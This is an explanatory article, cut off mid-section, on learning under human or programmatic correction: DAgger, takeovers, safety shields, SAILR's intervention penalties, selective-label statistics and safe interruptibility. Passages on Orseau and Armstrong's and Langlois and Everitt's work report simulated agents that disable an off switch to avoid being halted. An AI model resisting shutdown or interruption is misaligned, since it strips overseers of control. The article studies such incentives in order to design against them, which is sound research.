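# Does Reliable Human Correction Stop AI Systems from Learning to Detect Their Own Errors?

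## How a learner is corrected, and what it means to detect one's own errors

Many AI systems are corrected while they learn. An overseer, either a person or a program standing in for one, watches the system being trained (the learner) and steps in when it goes wrong. A record of the episode may then go into the learner's training data. Correction is reliable when the overseer catches all or nearly all errors before they take effect.

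A hypothetical robot arm moves metal parts from a tray to a fixture. Sometimes the gripper closes off-centre and the part begins to slip. Whenever a part is about to fall, a person at the controls stops the arm, fixes the grip and hands control back. After a month, no part has hit the floor. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar real set-up, in which robots from the company Physical Intelligence learn to make espresso while an expert operator watches some of the runs and takes over to correct mistakes. Dropping the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, counts as a critical mistake and fails the attempt.

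One prediction is that the arm learns almost nothing about its own failures. No part ever fell, so nothing in its data connects a slipping grip with a part on the floor, and once the operator leaves, the arm can't tell that a drop is coming. The opposite prediction is that the month of stops is unusually good training data. Every stop marks a moment when a competent judge saw an error, and moments marked "error" and "no error" are what a program needs to learn the difference.

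Both predictions have support in the robotics literature. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), a study of people who physically correct a moving robot, treats the decision to intervene as a sign of when a person judges that the robot needs help, which is the premise of the hopeful prediction. In *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues warn that takeovers can hide a robot's failures unless the records separate human control from autonomous control. In their example, a robot is washing a cup, and the operator may prevent a drop, reposition the cup or finish the washing, each of which teaches something different. The answer therefore depends a good deal on what the record of a correction contains and on what detecting an error means.

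### Copying demonstrations, and where copying fails

The simplest way to teach the arm involves no correction at all. A person guides it through the task many times, and the developers store each moment as a pair: the state $s$ (camera images, joint positions) and the action $a$ that the person took there. Behavioural cloning fits a policy $\pi_\theta$, a rule that maps states to actions, to those pairs. It adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to minimise

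$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\,[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)],$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrations. In words, it makes the demonstrator's actions as probable as possible in the states where the demonstrator took them. For continuous movements, Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, uses the squared distance between the predicted and the demonstrated action instead. Neither formula has a term for success or failure.

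Ordinary supervised learning assumes that the cases a model meets in use come from the same source as its training cases. This assumption fails for a policy controlling a robot, because the policy's own actions determine what it sees next. Suppose the arm closes its gripper a few millimetres off-centre. The demonstrator always gripped the part in the middle, so the data contain no example of what to do from here, and the next action is partly a guess. That action tilts the part, which makes the situation even less like anything in the demonstrations, and the action after that is worse. Researchers call the mismatch between the states in the demonstrations and the states the learner reaches covariate shift, and they call the growing deviation compounding error.

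The first small error can have many causes. Santana lists networks too small to reproduce the expert's decisions, too few demonstrations, noisy sensors and delayed motor commands. Demonstrators also overshoot turns and hesitate, and the learner copies these mistakes.

### The DAgger loop

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It collects the expert's advice in the situations the learner actually reaches. After an initial round of demonstrations, it runs as follows.

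1. The learner acts. The current policy carries out the task, and a log keeps every state it reaches, off-centre grips included.
2. The expert labels those states, giving for each one the action that the expert would have taken there.
3. The developers pool the new pairs with all the earlier ones, back to the original demonstrations.
4. They retrain the policy on the whole pool, and the new policy goes back to step 1.

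An early policy may reach states that no competent policy would visit. DAgger can therefore choose at random who acts at each time step, using the expert's action with probability $\beta$ and the learner's with probability $1-\beta$. The value of $\beta$ shrinks from round to round. In the simplest version, the expert has full control in the first round and none afterwards. The developers keep whichever policy does best on validation data. Ross and colleagues proved a bound on the final policy's errors. The expert need not be human. In one of their tests, a planning program supplied the labels for the video game Super Mario Bros.

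In the basic version of the loop, the expert doesn't prevent errors while the learner has control. If the learner grips a part badly, the part falls, and the expert's label affects only the next round of training. The label also doesn't record whether the learner made an error, because each stored pair contains a visited state and the expert's action in that state, but not the learner's own action. Anyone who had kept the learner's action could compare it with the expert's and mark the disagreements, but the algorithm doesn't use such marks.

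The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) draws this distinction between corrective feedback, which is about how to improve an action, and evaluative feedback, which is about how well the learner did. DAgger collects corrective feedback, but an error detector needs evaluative feedback or some way of deriving it.

### Five ways a correction enters training

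The expert label, as DAgger uses it, is one of five forms of correction that differ in what they leave behind.

Labelling is awkward for people. A driver who must keep steering when the wheel has no effect on the car, or affects it only at random times, gets poor feedback and steers badly. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets the human decide when to take control and keep it until the danger has passed, which is called a takeover. The algorithm adds only the human's actions during the recovery to the training set and leaves out the learner's drive towards the edge of the road. It also records the learner's "doubt" at the moment of takeover, measured by how much several copies of the network disagree about what to do.

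Later methods select their training data differently. *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (2023) describes two of them. IWR also trains on the robot's own movements before the takeover, at a lower weight, while Sirius removes the last stretch before the takeover because people need time to react. That stretch probably contains the mistake, so removing it makes sense for a policy that copies its data, but it may be the most valuable part of the log for a failure detector, a model that outputs the chance that the learner is failing. *ValueFormer* (Sa, Stulov and Bhageria, 2026) treats the takeover as a failure label and starts the label 1.5 seconds before the person took control, to allow for the operator's reaction time.

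The fullest record comes from *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The operator wears a headset that draws the robot's planned path in the air, and takes over before an expected error. While the operator steers, the policy keeps producing plans, and the system stores each unexecuted plan beside the movement the operator made from the same position. The data therefore show what the learner would have done and that a person refused it. The result of following the plan is unknown, which statisticians call a censored outcome, so an over-cautious refusal looks the same as a necessary one.

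Amin and colleagues mark every human correction as a good action and label each whole episode as a success or a failure. Episode labels need care when people have stepped in, because labeling a rescued run a success makes the near-drop part of a successful episode. Gao and colleagues therefore insist that a run with a takeover still counts as assisted, however well it ends.

With blocking, by contrast, the overseer stops or replaces the action before it happens. This is common in reinforcement learning, where the learner tries actions and adjusts to a numerical reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) built the blocker as a program called a shield, derived from a formal statement of what must never happen. One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Once opened, its valve must stay open for at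 least three seconds and can let in two litres a second, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. A learner that controls this valve never encounters an overflow. The shield can either remove unsafe actions before the learner chooses or replace an unsafe choice afterwards.

The learner proposed "open", the shield overwrote it with "stay closed", and some reward came back. Alshiekh and colleagues allow two answers to what the learner should then learn about "open".

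- In a block with a penalty, the unsafe proposal receives a punishment, and the learner can find out that the action is unsafe without ever suffering its consequences. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a reward of −100 for each blocked action in one of its set-ups.
- In a block without a penalty, the proposal receives whatever reward the safe replacement earned. Opening the valve on a nearly full tank then looks as good as leaving it closed. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this, because the shield stays on after training and the learner never has to avoid the action itself.

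*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sets out the possible training records. Let $s$ be the current state, $a$ the proposed action, $\tilde a$ the safe action that replaced it, $s'$ the next state and $r$ the reward that $\tilde a$ earned. A block without a penalty is recorded as $(s, a, s', r)$, and a block with a penalty is recorded the same way but with a deduction from $r$. A developer can also store $(s, \tilde a, s', r)$, which omits the proposal. This has the advantage of crediting the reward to the action that earned it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise advises that the part of the system that estimates the value of actions should learn from the executed action and not only from the unsafe proposal. Krasowski and colleagues also describe a combination that keeps both the penalised proposal and the safe action.

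A correction is a silent repair when the record keeps only the replacement. This also happens outside robotics, when an editor fixes a language model's draft before it goes out and the archive keeps only the final text.

The two predictions about the robot arm depend on whether the learner experiences the consequences of its error and whether its data mark the error as an error. The five forms of correction differ in both respects.

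| Form of correction | Does the mistaken action take effect? | Do the training data mark the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert label | Yes, while the learner has control | Only if the log also keeps the learner's own action |
| Takeover | In part, or not at all if the person acts early | Yes, if the log keeps the moment of takeover or the rejected plan |
| Block with a penalty | No | Yes, through the penalty |
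| Block without a penalty | No | No; the error earns the reward of its replacement |
| Silent repair | No | No; the error is absent |

### Three abilities that are easy to confuse

When the operator finally walks away from the arm, "it has learned about its failures" could mean several things.

Detecting one's own errors could mean that a robot arm acts safely alone. This can be tested by removing the overseer and counting dropped parts, but the count reveals little about how the arm succeeds. In *FailPoint-X*, a benchmark for robots trained on takeovers, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out that a higher success rate may come from avoiding errors or from recovering after them. Either could happen without any internal signal that something is wrong. For example, an arm that always grips parts in the centre drops none of them, so it has never had to recognise a bad grip.

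Behaving well does not give a learner the separate ability to recognise a particular error as it happens, such as a failing grip. Sa and colleagues describe a sandwich-making robot that produces the same kinds of output (movement commands, joint positions, a video stream) whether it is working properly, stuck on a lettuce leaf or about to add a second patty by mistake. An operator cannot tell from any of these which is the case. Testing recognition requires a list of true errors, which is hard to draw up. Li and colleagues found the start of a failure ambiguous enough that their annotator marks an interval rather than a single frame, from the earliest point at which the failure may have begun to the point by which it has certainly happened. It also matters whose errors are listed, because a learner's own errors arise from its own blind spots, and a detector that catches mistakes planted by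 someone else may miss them.

Finally, a learner's confidence is calibrated if, among the grips to which it gives an 80% chance of holding, 80% hold. Calibration is a property of many predictions taken together, so no single grip can confirm or refute it.

Self-monitoring is the ability to tell without help that one is failing or about to fail. It draws on recognition and calibration, and the usual measures show how a learner can have either without the other.

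### Measuring confidence

Suppose a model answers $n$ questions and attaches a confidence $p_i$ between 0 and 1 to each answer. Let $y_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Expected calibration error sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $b$ by the number of answers $n_b$ in it:

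$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

Zero is perfect. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$, and again lower is better. It penalises poor calibration and rewards a model for being more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures discrimination, which is how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the score's scale. The curve plots the share of right answers above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, as the threshold varies. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

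Now let three models each answer ten questions, and let each get seven right.

| Model | Confidence it reports | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 70% on all ten answers | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Graded | 100% on five answers, all right; 40% on the other five, of which two are right | 0 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Squeezed | 60% on the seven right answers, 50% on the three wrong ones | 0.43 | 0.19 | 1.00 |

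The constant model is perfectly calibrated, since it reports 70% confidence on every answer and 70% of its answers are right. But its confidence is useless for detecting errors. It has learned only its average accuracy, so its right and wrong answers get the same number and no threshold can separate them. The squeezed model's percentages are badly wrong, yet a rule that flags every answer below 55% would catch all three of its errors and raise no false alarms. Its Brier score is also better than the constant model's. A developer with some marked answers could correct the squeezed model's percentages by rescaling them, but rescaling can't help the constant model because every answer would still have the same number.

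## What formal analysis says about learning under perfect correction

The pessimistic prediction about the robot arm is, in statistical terms, a claim about missing data. Let $Y=1$ if an attempt would fail without help and $Y=0$ if it would succeed, and let $Z=1$ if the overseer steps in. A failure detector has to estimate

$$p(x) = P(Y=1 \mid x),$$

where $x$ is whatever the detector can observe, such as a camera image of the grip. If the overseer stays out, the attempt runs its course and the log records $Y$. If the overseer steps in, $Y$ is a censored outcome. An overseer who prevents every failure therefore leaves a log in which every observed outcome is a success. A detector trained only on those outcomes puts the risk at zero for every grip, good or bad.

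Courts and hospitals have the same problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would miss the hearing only if the judge releases them. *Prediction under interventions* (2023) points out that nobody can know how a treated patient would have fared under a different treatment. *From algorithms to action* (2022) calls the expected outcome without treatment the "untreated risk" and notes that the control group of a randomised trial would reveal it. For the robot arm, a control group would be a random sample of attempts in which the operator does nothing, so gathering it means allowing some of the drops the operator is there to prevent.

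The optimistic prediction starts from the same log but counts the interventions as data. The chance of failure splits into two parts:

$$p(x) = P(Z=1\mid x)\,P(Y=1\mid Z=1,x) + P(Z=0\mid x)\,P(Y=1\mid Z=0,x).$$

If the overseer catches every failure, the second part is zero and $p(x)=q(x)\,c(x)$, where $q(x)$ is how often the overseer steps in and $c(x)$ is the share of those interventions that were necessary. We can learn $q$ but not $c$ from a log that marks interventions, so the log alone only bounds the risk between 0 and $q(x)$. If the overseer steps in exactly when a failure would otherwise follow, $c$ equals 1 and the interventions are perfect failure labels. The two predictions therefore differ on whether the log marks interventions and how many of them were necessary.

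*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes that human decisions in general can stand in for missing outcomes where experts decide similar cases in the same way and there is reason to credit this to expertise. The usual statistical correction for missing outcomes gives more weight to observed cases that resemble the unobserved ones. But if an operator stops every badly off-centre grip, the log has no completed attempt of that kind to weight. The paper argues that standard corrections often fail on such data even when no hidden variable influenced the experts. Relying on consistency can also introduce errors, because an operator may be consistently too cautious about shiny parts.

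*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows what goes wrong when developers treat a decision as an outcome. The study covered 2,497 patients hospitalised after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, doctors had withdrawn or limited life support, or another terminal event had intervened, so nobody knows whether they would have recovered. Counting all of these patients as non-recoveries produces a model that largely learns to predict when doctors stop treatment. The study instead used three to five experts' estimates of each patient's chance of recovery under continued treatment. Models that distinguished recoveries from non-recoveries about equally well among patients with known outcomes still gave substantially different probabilities for the others. Limiting treatment can hide recoveries, whereas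 a robot's overseer hides failures, but a good score on the attempts the overseer left alone is likewise weak evidence about the attempts the overseer stopped.

### Ten thousand attempts

Suppose the arm makes 10,000 attempts, of which 500 would fail without help, and the detector's only input is whether the grip is off-centre. Without help, 400 of the 1,600 off-centre grips (25%) and 100 of the 8,400 centred grips (1.2%) would fail. The detector learns the share of attempts in each group logged as failures.

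**(a) The operator catches all 500 and logs them.** The detector learns the true risks, 25% and 1.2%, although no part ever fell. This case supports the optimistic prediction most strongly, because it shows that a learner can acquire a calibrated estimate of its risk of failure without failing.

The labels still do not show what a drop would have damaged or what caused the error. In an example from Gao and colleagues' survey, a gripper closes without securing a cup. The cause could be an outdated position estimate, an unsuitable grasp or a late movement. Gao and colleagues stress that the event records an outcome and that finding the cause takes further evidence. The labels also describe the policy that produced the errors. After the developers retrain the arm, some of those errors disappear and it may make new ones.

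**(b) The operator catches all 500 errors and silently repairs them.** The log contains 10,000 successes, so the detector learns a 0% error rate for both groups. Its accuracy measured against this log would be perfect.

Hospitals face a version of this problem when they compare a risk model's warnings with patients' later outcomes. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a model that predicts whether patients with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure holds, and the correct warning looks like a false alarm. The models that prompt the most successful treatment can therefore appear the least accurate. Retraining on these outcomes without accounting for the treatment would teach the model to stop giving the warnings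 that worked.

**(c) The operator catches all 500, and also stops 1,000 attempts that would have succeeded.** Only a third of the 1,500 interventions mark real errors. What the detector learns depends on which attempts the operator stops needlessly. If the needless stops are split between off-centre and centred grips in the same proportion as the necessary ones, the operator stops 1,200 off-centre grips and 300 centred ones, and the detector learns risks of 75% and 3.6%. Both figures are three times too high, but the detector still ranks off-centre grips as riskier. A developer who knew that only a third of the stops were necessary could restore the calibration by dividing both figures by three.

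Suppose instead that the needless stops all involve 1,000 shiny parts whose glare makes a sound, centred grip look loose. A detector that can pick up the glare learns to predict what the operator will do, so it estimates that shiny parts fail 100% of the time, although none would fail, and ranks them above the off-centre grips. Rescaling can't fix this because the order is wrong.

The developers cannot tell from the log which of the two patterns holds, so they need outcomes for some of the stopped attempts. Suppose they pick 150 of the 1,500 at random and let them run. About 50 parts fall, and the developers can estimate the share of stops that were necessary to within about 8 percentage points. They can sometimes get the outcomes from a simulator instead, without breaking any parts, as is done for takeovers in self-driving cars.

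**(d) The operator catches only 450.** Suppose that the 50 missed failures all come from centred grips, perhaps because those parts have a film of oil that the operator can't see. If the developers use only interventions as failure labels, the 50 drops count as successes. The detector then learns a risk of 25% for off-centre grips, which is correct, and 0.6% for centred ones, which is half the true figure. It would learn to predict success confidently for oily parts with centred grips, which are the cases the operator misses. If the log also records dropped parts, the detector gets all 500 labels and learns the correct risks. The 50 drops are also the only evidence that the operator has a blind spot.

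| Case | Attempts marked as failures | Learned risk, off-centre (true: 25%) | Learned risk, centred (true: 1.2%) | Learned risk overall (true: 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) All caught and logged | 500 | 25% | 1.2% | 5% |
| (b) All silently repaired | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| (c) 1,000 needless stops in the same pattern | 1,500 | 75% | 3.6% | 15% |
| (d) 450 caught, drops not logged | 450 | 25% | 0.6% | 4.5% |
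| (d) 450 caught, drops logged | 500 | 25% | 1.2% | 5% |

Catching 450 failures and recording the rest thus teaches the detector far more than catching all 500 and recording none.

### When failures become rare

Suppose the arm improves until only 5 attempts in 10,000 would fail. Even in case (a), 10,000 attempts would then give the detector only five failures to learn from. The true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 12 in 10,000, so even the average risk is uncertain, and splitting the five failures by type of grip leaves very few examples of each.

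Testing the detector is just as hard. A detector that catches only 55% of failures would still flag all five failures in a fresh batch of 10,000 attempts about one time in twenty, so a perfect score on that batch doesn't show that the detector is reliable. False alarms also matter more when failures are rare. If a detector catches every failure and wrongly flags 1% of sound attempts, a batch of 10,000 with 500 failures produces 95 false alarms, and 84% of all its alarms are real. With 5 failures, the same detector raises about 100 false alarms, and fewer than 5% of all its alarms are real.

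Needless interventions damage the labels in a similar way. If the operator still makes 1,000 of them, only 5 of the 1,005 interventions correspond to real errors. Collecting 500 real failures would take a million attempts, and a person would have to watch every attempt, so labour is a central cost in experiments with rare catastrophes.

Failures would be just as scarce without correction. An arm working alone would also fail only five times in 10,000 attempts, and each failure would break a part. But a broken part is clear evidence of a failure, while a logged intervention depends on the operator's judgement. With so few real errors, a handful of misjudgements can outnumber them.

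### What DAgger's error bound guarantees

The best-known formal result on learning from corrections concerns good actions and not failure detection. Ross and colleagues consider a task of $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost when policy $\pi$ acts, and let $\pi^*$ be the expert. For behavioural cloning, let $\epsilon$ be the chance that the learner's action differs from the expert's in the states that the expert visits. Then

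$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

The square comes from compounding error. Over $T$ steps, the chance of making a first mistake is at most about $T\epsilon$, and up to $T$ further steps can go wrong after it. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the number of mistakes does grow quadratically. The learner is trained to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use it predicts from its own previous output. For an error rate of 0.1% and a sequence of 100 items, their formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if each mistake did not affect later predictions.

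For DAgger, let $\epsilon_N$ be the average error of the best single policy on the states collected over $N$ rounds, which are mostly states that the learner itself reached. Then at least one of the policies that DAgger produces satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1),$$

where $O(1)$ is a term that does not grow with $T$. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes every action after it. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ stays small however long the task is, and the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. If one slip ruins everything that follows, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the advantage disappears. A shattered glass is an error of this second kind, as are many of the errors that people supervise robots to prevent.

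The proof also requires the training loss to be bounded and strongly convex, curving upward towards a single best solution. Deep networks do not generally satisfy the convexity condition. The loss must also be at least as large as the rate of disagreement with the expert. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to $uT$, with unlimited attempts in each round. With a fixed number of attempts per round, Ross and colleagues' corresponding guarantee needs on the order of $u^2T^2$ rounds and holds only with high probability. If no policy the learner can represent imitates the expert well, $\epsilon_N$ stays large and the bound is weak.

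The guarantee also requires the expert's share of control, averaged over the rounds, to shrink towards zero. If an overseer takes over before every mistake and keeps doing so in every round, the learner never reaches the states that follow its mistakes, so the data never include the expert's advice for those states. The guarantee then no longer applies. If the expert always has control, the data are ordinary demonstrations and only the bound for behavioural cloning holds.

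Even when every condition holds, the theorem doesn't show whether the learner can tell that a particular action is wrong. The policy outputs an action without a confidence estimate, and $\epsilon_N$ is an average over states. Suppose two policies each disagree with the expert in 1% of states. One makes all its mistakes on oily parts, where a detector could learn to predict them, while the other's mistakes look no different from its good actions. The bound is the same for both. A developer who measured the 1% could attach a confidence of 99% to every action, which would be calibrated as a forecast of agreement with the expert but useless for picking out errors, like the constant model in the earlier comparison. Disagreement also isn't the same as failure, since two different grips may both hold.

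### SAILR: turning an intervention into a penalty

DAgger's learner has to reach bad states to learn from them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) proves a guarantee for learners when a program stops them before they reach such states. Its algorithm, SAILR, relies on a backup policy $\mu$ that is reasonably safe from the starting position but need not be good at the task. For a moving robot, the backup policy might simply brake.

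At each step the learner proposes an action $a$ in state $s$. The program estimates $\bar Q(s,a)$, the chance of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the robot takes $a$ and the backup policy acts from then on, with later failures counting for less. It also estimates $\bar Q(s,\mu)$, the same chance if the backup policy takes over at once. It blocks the proposal if

$$\bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu) > \eta,$$

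where $\eta$ is a threshold that the developers set. The program thus compares the two risks instead of blocking whatever is dangerous in absolute terms. In a state where the backup policy is no safer than the learner, a takeover would achieve nothing, and the rule lets the learner continue.

After a block, the backup policy steers the real robot to safety, but the learner's training data leave out this rescue. They instead contain the blocked proposal, a penalty (a reward of −1 in the main theorem) and a move to an artificial end state where the learner earns nothing more. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains on this altered task, in which being stopped is worse than a real failure, since a real failure earns zero.

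The theorem concerns the trained policy $\hat\pi$ once the developers have removed the blocking program. Write $V(\pi)$ for a policy's expected reward and $F(\pi)$ for its chance of reaching an unsafe state, both in the original task and both giving less weight to later events through a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. Let $\kappa$ be the amount by which $\hat\pi$ falls short of the best possible policy in the altered task. Then

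$$F(\hat\pi) \le \bar Q(\mu) + \frac{\min\{\sigma+\eta,\,2\gamma\}}{1-\gamma} + \kappa,$$

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P_G(\pi^*) + \kappa.$$

The first line is the safety guarantee. $\bar Q(\mu)$ is the estimated risk of the backup policy from the start of the task, and $\sigma$ measures how much the risk estimates may understate the true risk. If the estimates are cautious, the threshold is zero and training succeeds, the learner acting alone is about as safe as the backup policy.

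The second line bounds the learner's loss in performance. $\pi^*$ is any policy that one would like the learner to match, and $P_G(\pi^*)$ is the chance, again discounted, that the program would have blocked it at some point. For $\gamma=0.99$, the largest possible total reward is 100. If $P_G(\pi^*)$ is 1%, the learner may lose up to 2 of those 100 points, plus $\kappa$. This loss comes from the needless stops in case (c) of the worked example. The altered data give a harmless blocked action the same penalty as a disastrous one, so the learner avoids both.

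The guarantee also depends on a property that Wagener and colleagues call partial, which requires the program to leave at least one action open wherever it blocks another. Without this property, a policy can earn more reward by accepting the penalty. In their toy example, a first move earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state where the program blocks every action. If the later penalty is smaller than that reward, the best policy in the altered task makes that move and is blocked every time, and once the program is removed, the same policy enters the unsafe state every time.

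Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots. The first, a point robot, was rewarded for moving fast around a circle of radius 5 but had to stay within 2.5 units of the centre line, so the path with the highest reward ran outside the safe zone. Its backup policy was to brake. The second, a standard simulated runner called the half-cheetah, was rewarded for forward speed but had to keep one of its links between two heights. They compared SAILR with methods that treat safety as a constraint during training, using 10 random seeds for the point robot and 8 for the half-cheetah.

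With the point robot, SAILR outperformed the other methods on reward, safety after training and violations during training. With the half-cheetah, it had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training, and its reward afterwards was comparable to that of the established method CPO. Safety after training depended on the blocking rule. One rule blocked any action that would take the link out of range at the next step. It allowed no violations during training, but the resulting policy was consistently unsafe on its own. Wagener and colleagues think this rule was probably not partial, because there may have been no safe action left by the time it intervened. A rule based on a planner that looked 16 steps ahead produced policies that were consistently safe on their own.

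In some of the tests, the theorem's safety bound is also too loose to guarantee anything. Both robots used a discount factor of 0.99, so the bound includes the threshold multiplied by 100. That term is 20 for the half-cheetah's planner, which had a threshold of 0.2, and 8 for one version of the point robot, which had a threshold of 0.08. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the only evidence of safety in those settings comes from the simulations. The bound can still be informative for the version of the point robot that estimated risk with a physical model, because its threshold was zero.

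SAILR is strong evidence that a learner can come to act safely without experiencing the failures it avoids, provided its training data includes the penalty. As with DAgger, the guarantee covers only the learner's actions. The learner's estimates of future reward may well drop near a likely block, and a developer could try to use them as a warning signal, but the theorem does not guarantee that this signal is calibrated or even present in the finished policy. The best policy in the altered task never triggers a block, so as training succeeds, the learner produces fewer examples of the errors it would need to recognise.

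### Learners that ignore interruptions

Some designers want interruptions to have no influence on a learner's behaviour, which is the opposite of SAILR. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors or 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts down the robot and carries it inside, so it receives no reward. A robot that counts these interruptions as part of its task has a reason to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor job more important. In other settings, the same reasoning could lead a learner to disable its off switch.

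Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change to the learner's policy, as if the learner had chosen the safe action itself. Whether the interruption then affects learning depends on the update rule. Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep a table $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward to expect after action $a$ in state $s$. After receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, two standard algorithms move the entry towards different targets:

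$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}}).$$

Q-learning updates its value estimates as if the best available action comes next, whatever actually happens. Sarsa uses the action that does come next, so a forced action lowers the estimated value of everything that led up to it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, meaning that it eventually chooses the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Sarsa is not, but it becomes safely interruptible if its update draws the next action from the learner's own policy instead of using the forced one.

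A two-state example from their proof shows the size of the effect. The learner can stay for a reward of 0.9 per step, or earn 1 per step by moving through a second state where an interruption may force an action worth 0. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.5$, staying is worth 1.8 in total and moving is worth 2 without interruptions. If interruptions occur at least half the time, one trip through the second state followed by uninterrupted movement is worth at most 1.75. A learner that takes interruptions into account therefore stays, while a safely interruptible one moves.

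The proof requires that the overseer sometimes fail to interrupt. If interruption is certain in some situation, the learner never sees where its own actions lead and may never find the best policy. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the probability of interruption approach 1 slowly. In one of their schedules, the chance that an interruption fails to happen on the $n$th visit to a state is $c'/\sqrt{n}$, where $c'$ is a constant of at most 1. Suppose the overseer always wants to stop a robot at the edge of a cliff. With $c'=1$, the robot keeps control on about 200 of its first 10,000 visits there, and on those visits it can learn what happens if it keeps going. A smaller $c'$ makes such visits rarer and learning slower.

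The design produces a learner that does not avoid useful work merely because people tend to interrupt it, and that has no incentive to resist or seek interruptions. An over-cautious overseer doesn't distort its values either, so the 1,000 needless stops in case (c) would do no lasting harm to its policy. But the design discards the overseer's judgement. In SAILR, the learner treats a block as evidence that its proposal was bad. In interruptible Q-learning, the update credits the reward to the forced action and records nothing about the rejected proposal. The learner can discover that a cliff is dangerous only when nobody stops it and it receives the reward for falling. Because learning depends on that reward, Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have specified it correctly.

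Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended these results to any process that changes a learner's actions between choice and execution, including physical damage. They found that a learner that ignores an overseer's interventions also ignores damage. In one small simulated world, a supervisor may halt the learner unless it first disables an off switch. In another, a bottle of whisky on the learner's path gives a small reward but makes most of its later actions random. The Q-learning agent left the off switch alone and drank the whisky. Agents trained with standard Sarsa or an evolutionary algorithm that directly maximised total reward avoided the whisky and disabled the switch. The Q-learning agent ignored both changes because it valued its actions as if they would always take effect as chosen.

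Langlois and Everitt point out that the designer can change this by choosing which action the log stores. If it stores the action the learner chose, rather than the one that took effect, Q-learning treats the modification as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. A designer could therefore build an interruptible learner that takes account of damage but still ignores its overseer. The system could also still use the overseer's judgements, since neither set of proofs rules out training a separate failure detector on the logged interruptions, as in case (a), while the policy learns as though they had never happened.

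## Experiments in which unsafe actions are blocked during training

SAILR's guarantee depends on a penalty for every blocked action. Experiments with learners whose actions are blocked show how much that penalty matters. In most of them, a shield or a person blocks unsafe actions during training. The researchers then either remove the protection and count accidents, or leave it on and count how often the learner still proposes unsafe actions.

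### Hiding unsafe actions from the learner

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, trained learners on six grid tasks in which they could see only part of their surroundings. In Obstacle, the learner must cross a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move will take it. In Evade, it must reach a door while a faster robot chases it, and in Refuel, it must drive a rover across the grid without running out of energy.

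Their shield keeps a list of every position the learner could be in, given what it has seen and done so far. It allows an action only if the action would leave a safe route to the goal from every position on the list. To build the shield, the designers need to know which moves are possible, but not how probable each outcome is. The learner chooses only from the allowed actions, so it never proposes an unsafe action that would have to be blocked or penalized.

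Carr and colleagues compared four set-ups: no shield, a permanent shield, a shield that they switched off suddenly, and one that they phased out.

| Set-up | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 (63%) | 1,023 (20%) |
| Permanent shield | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 (37%) | 502 (10%) |
| Gradual removal | 27 (0.5%) | 5 (0.1%) |

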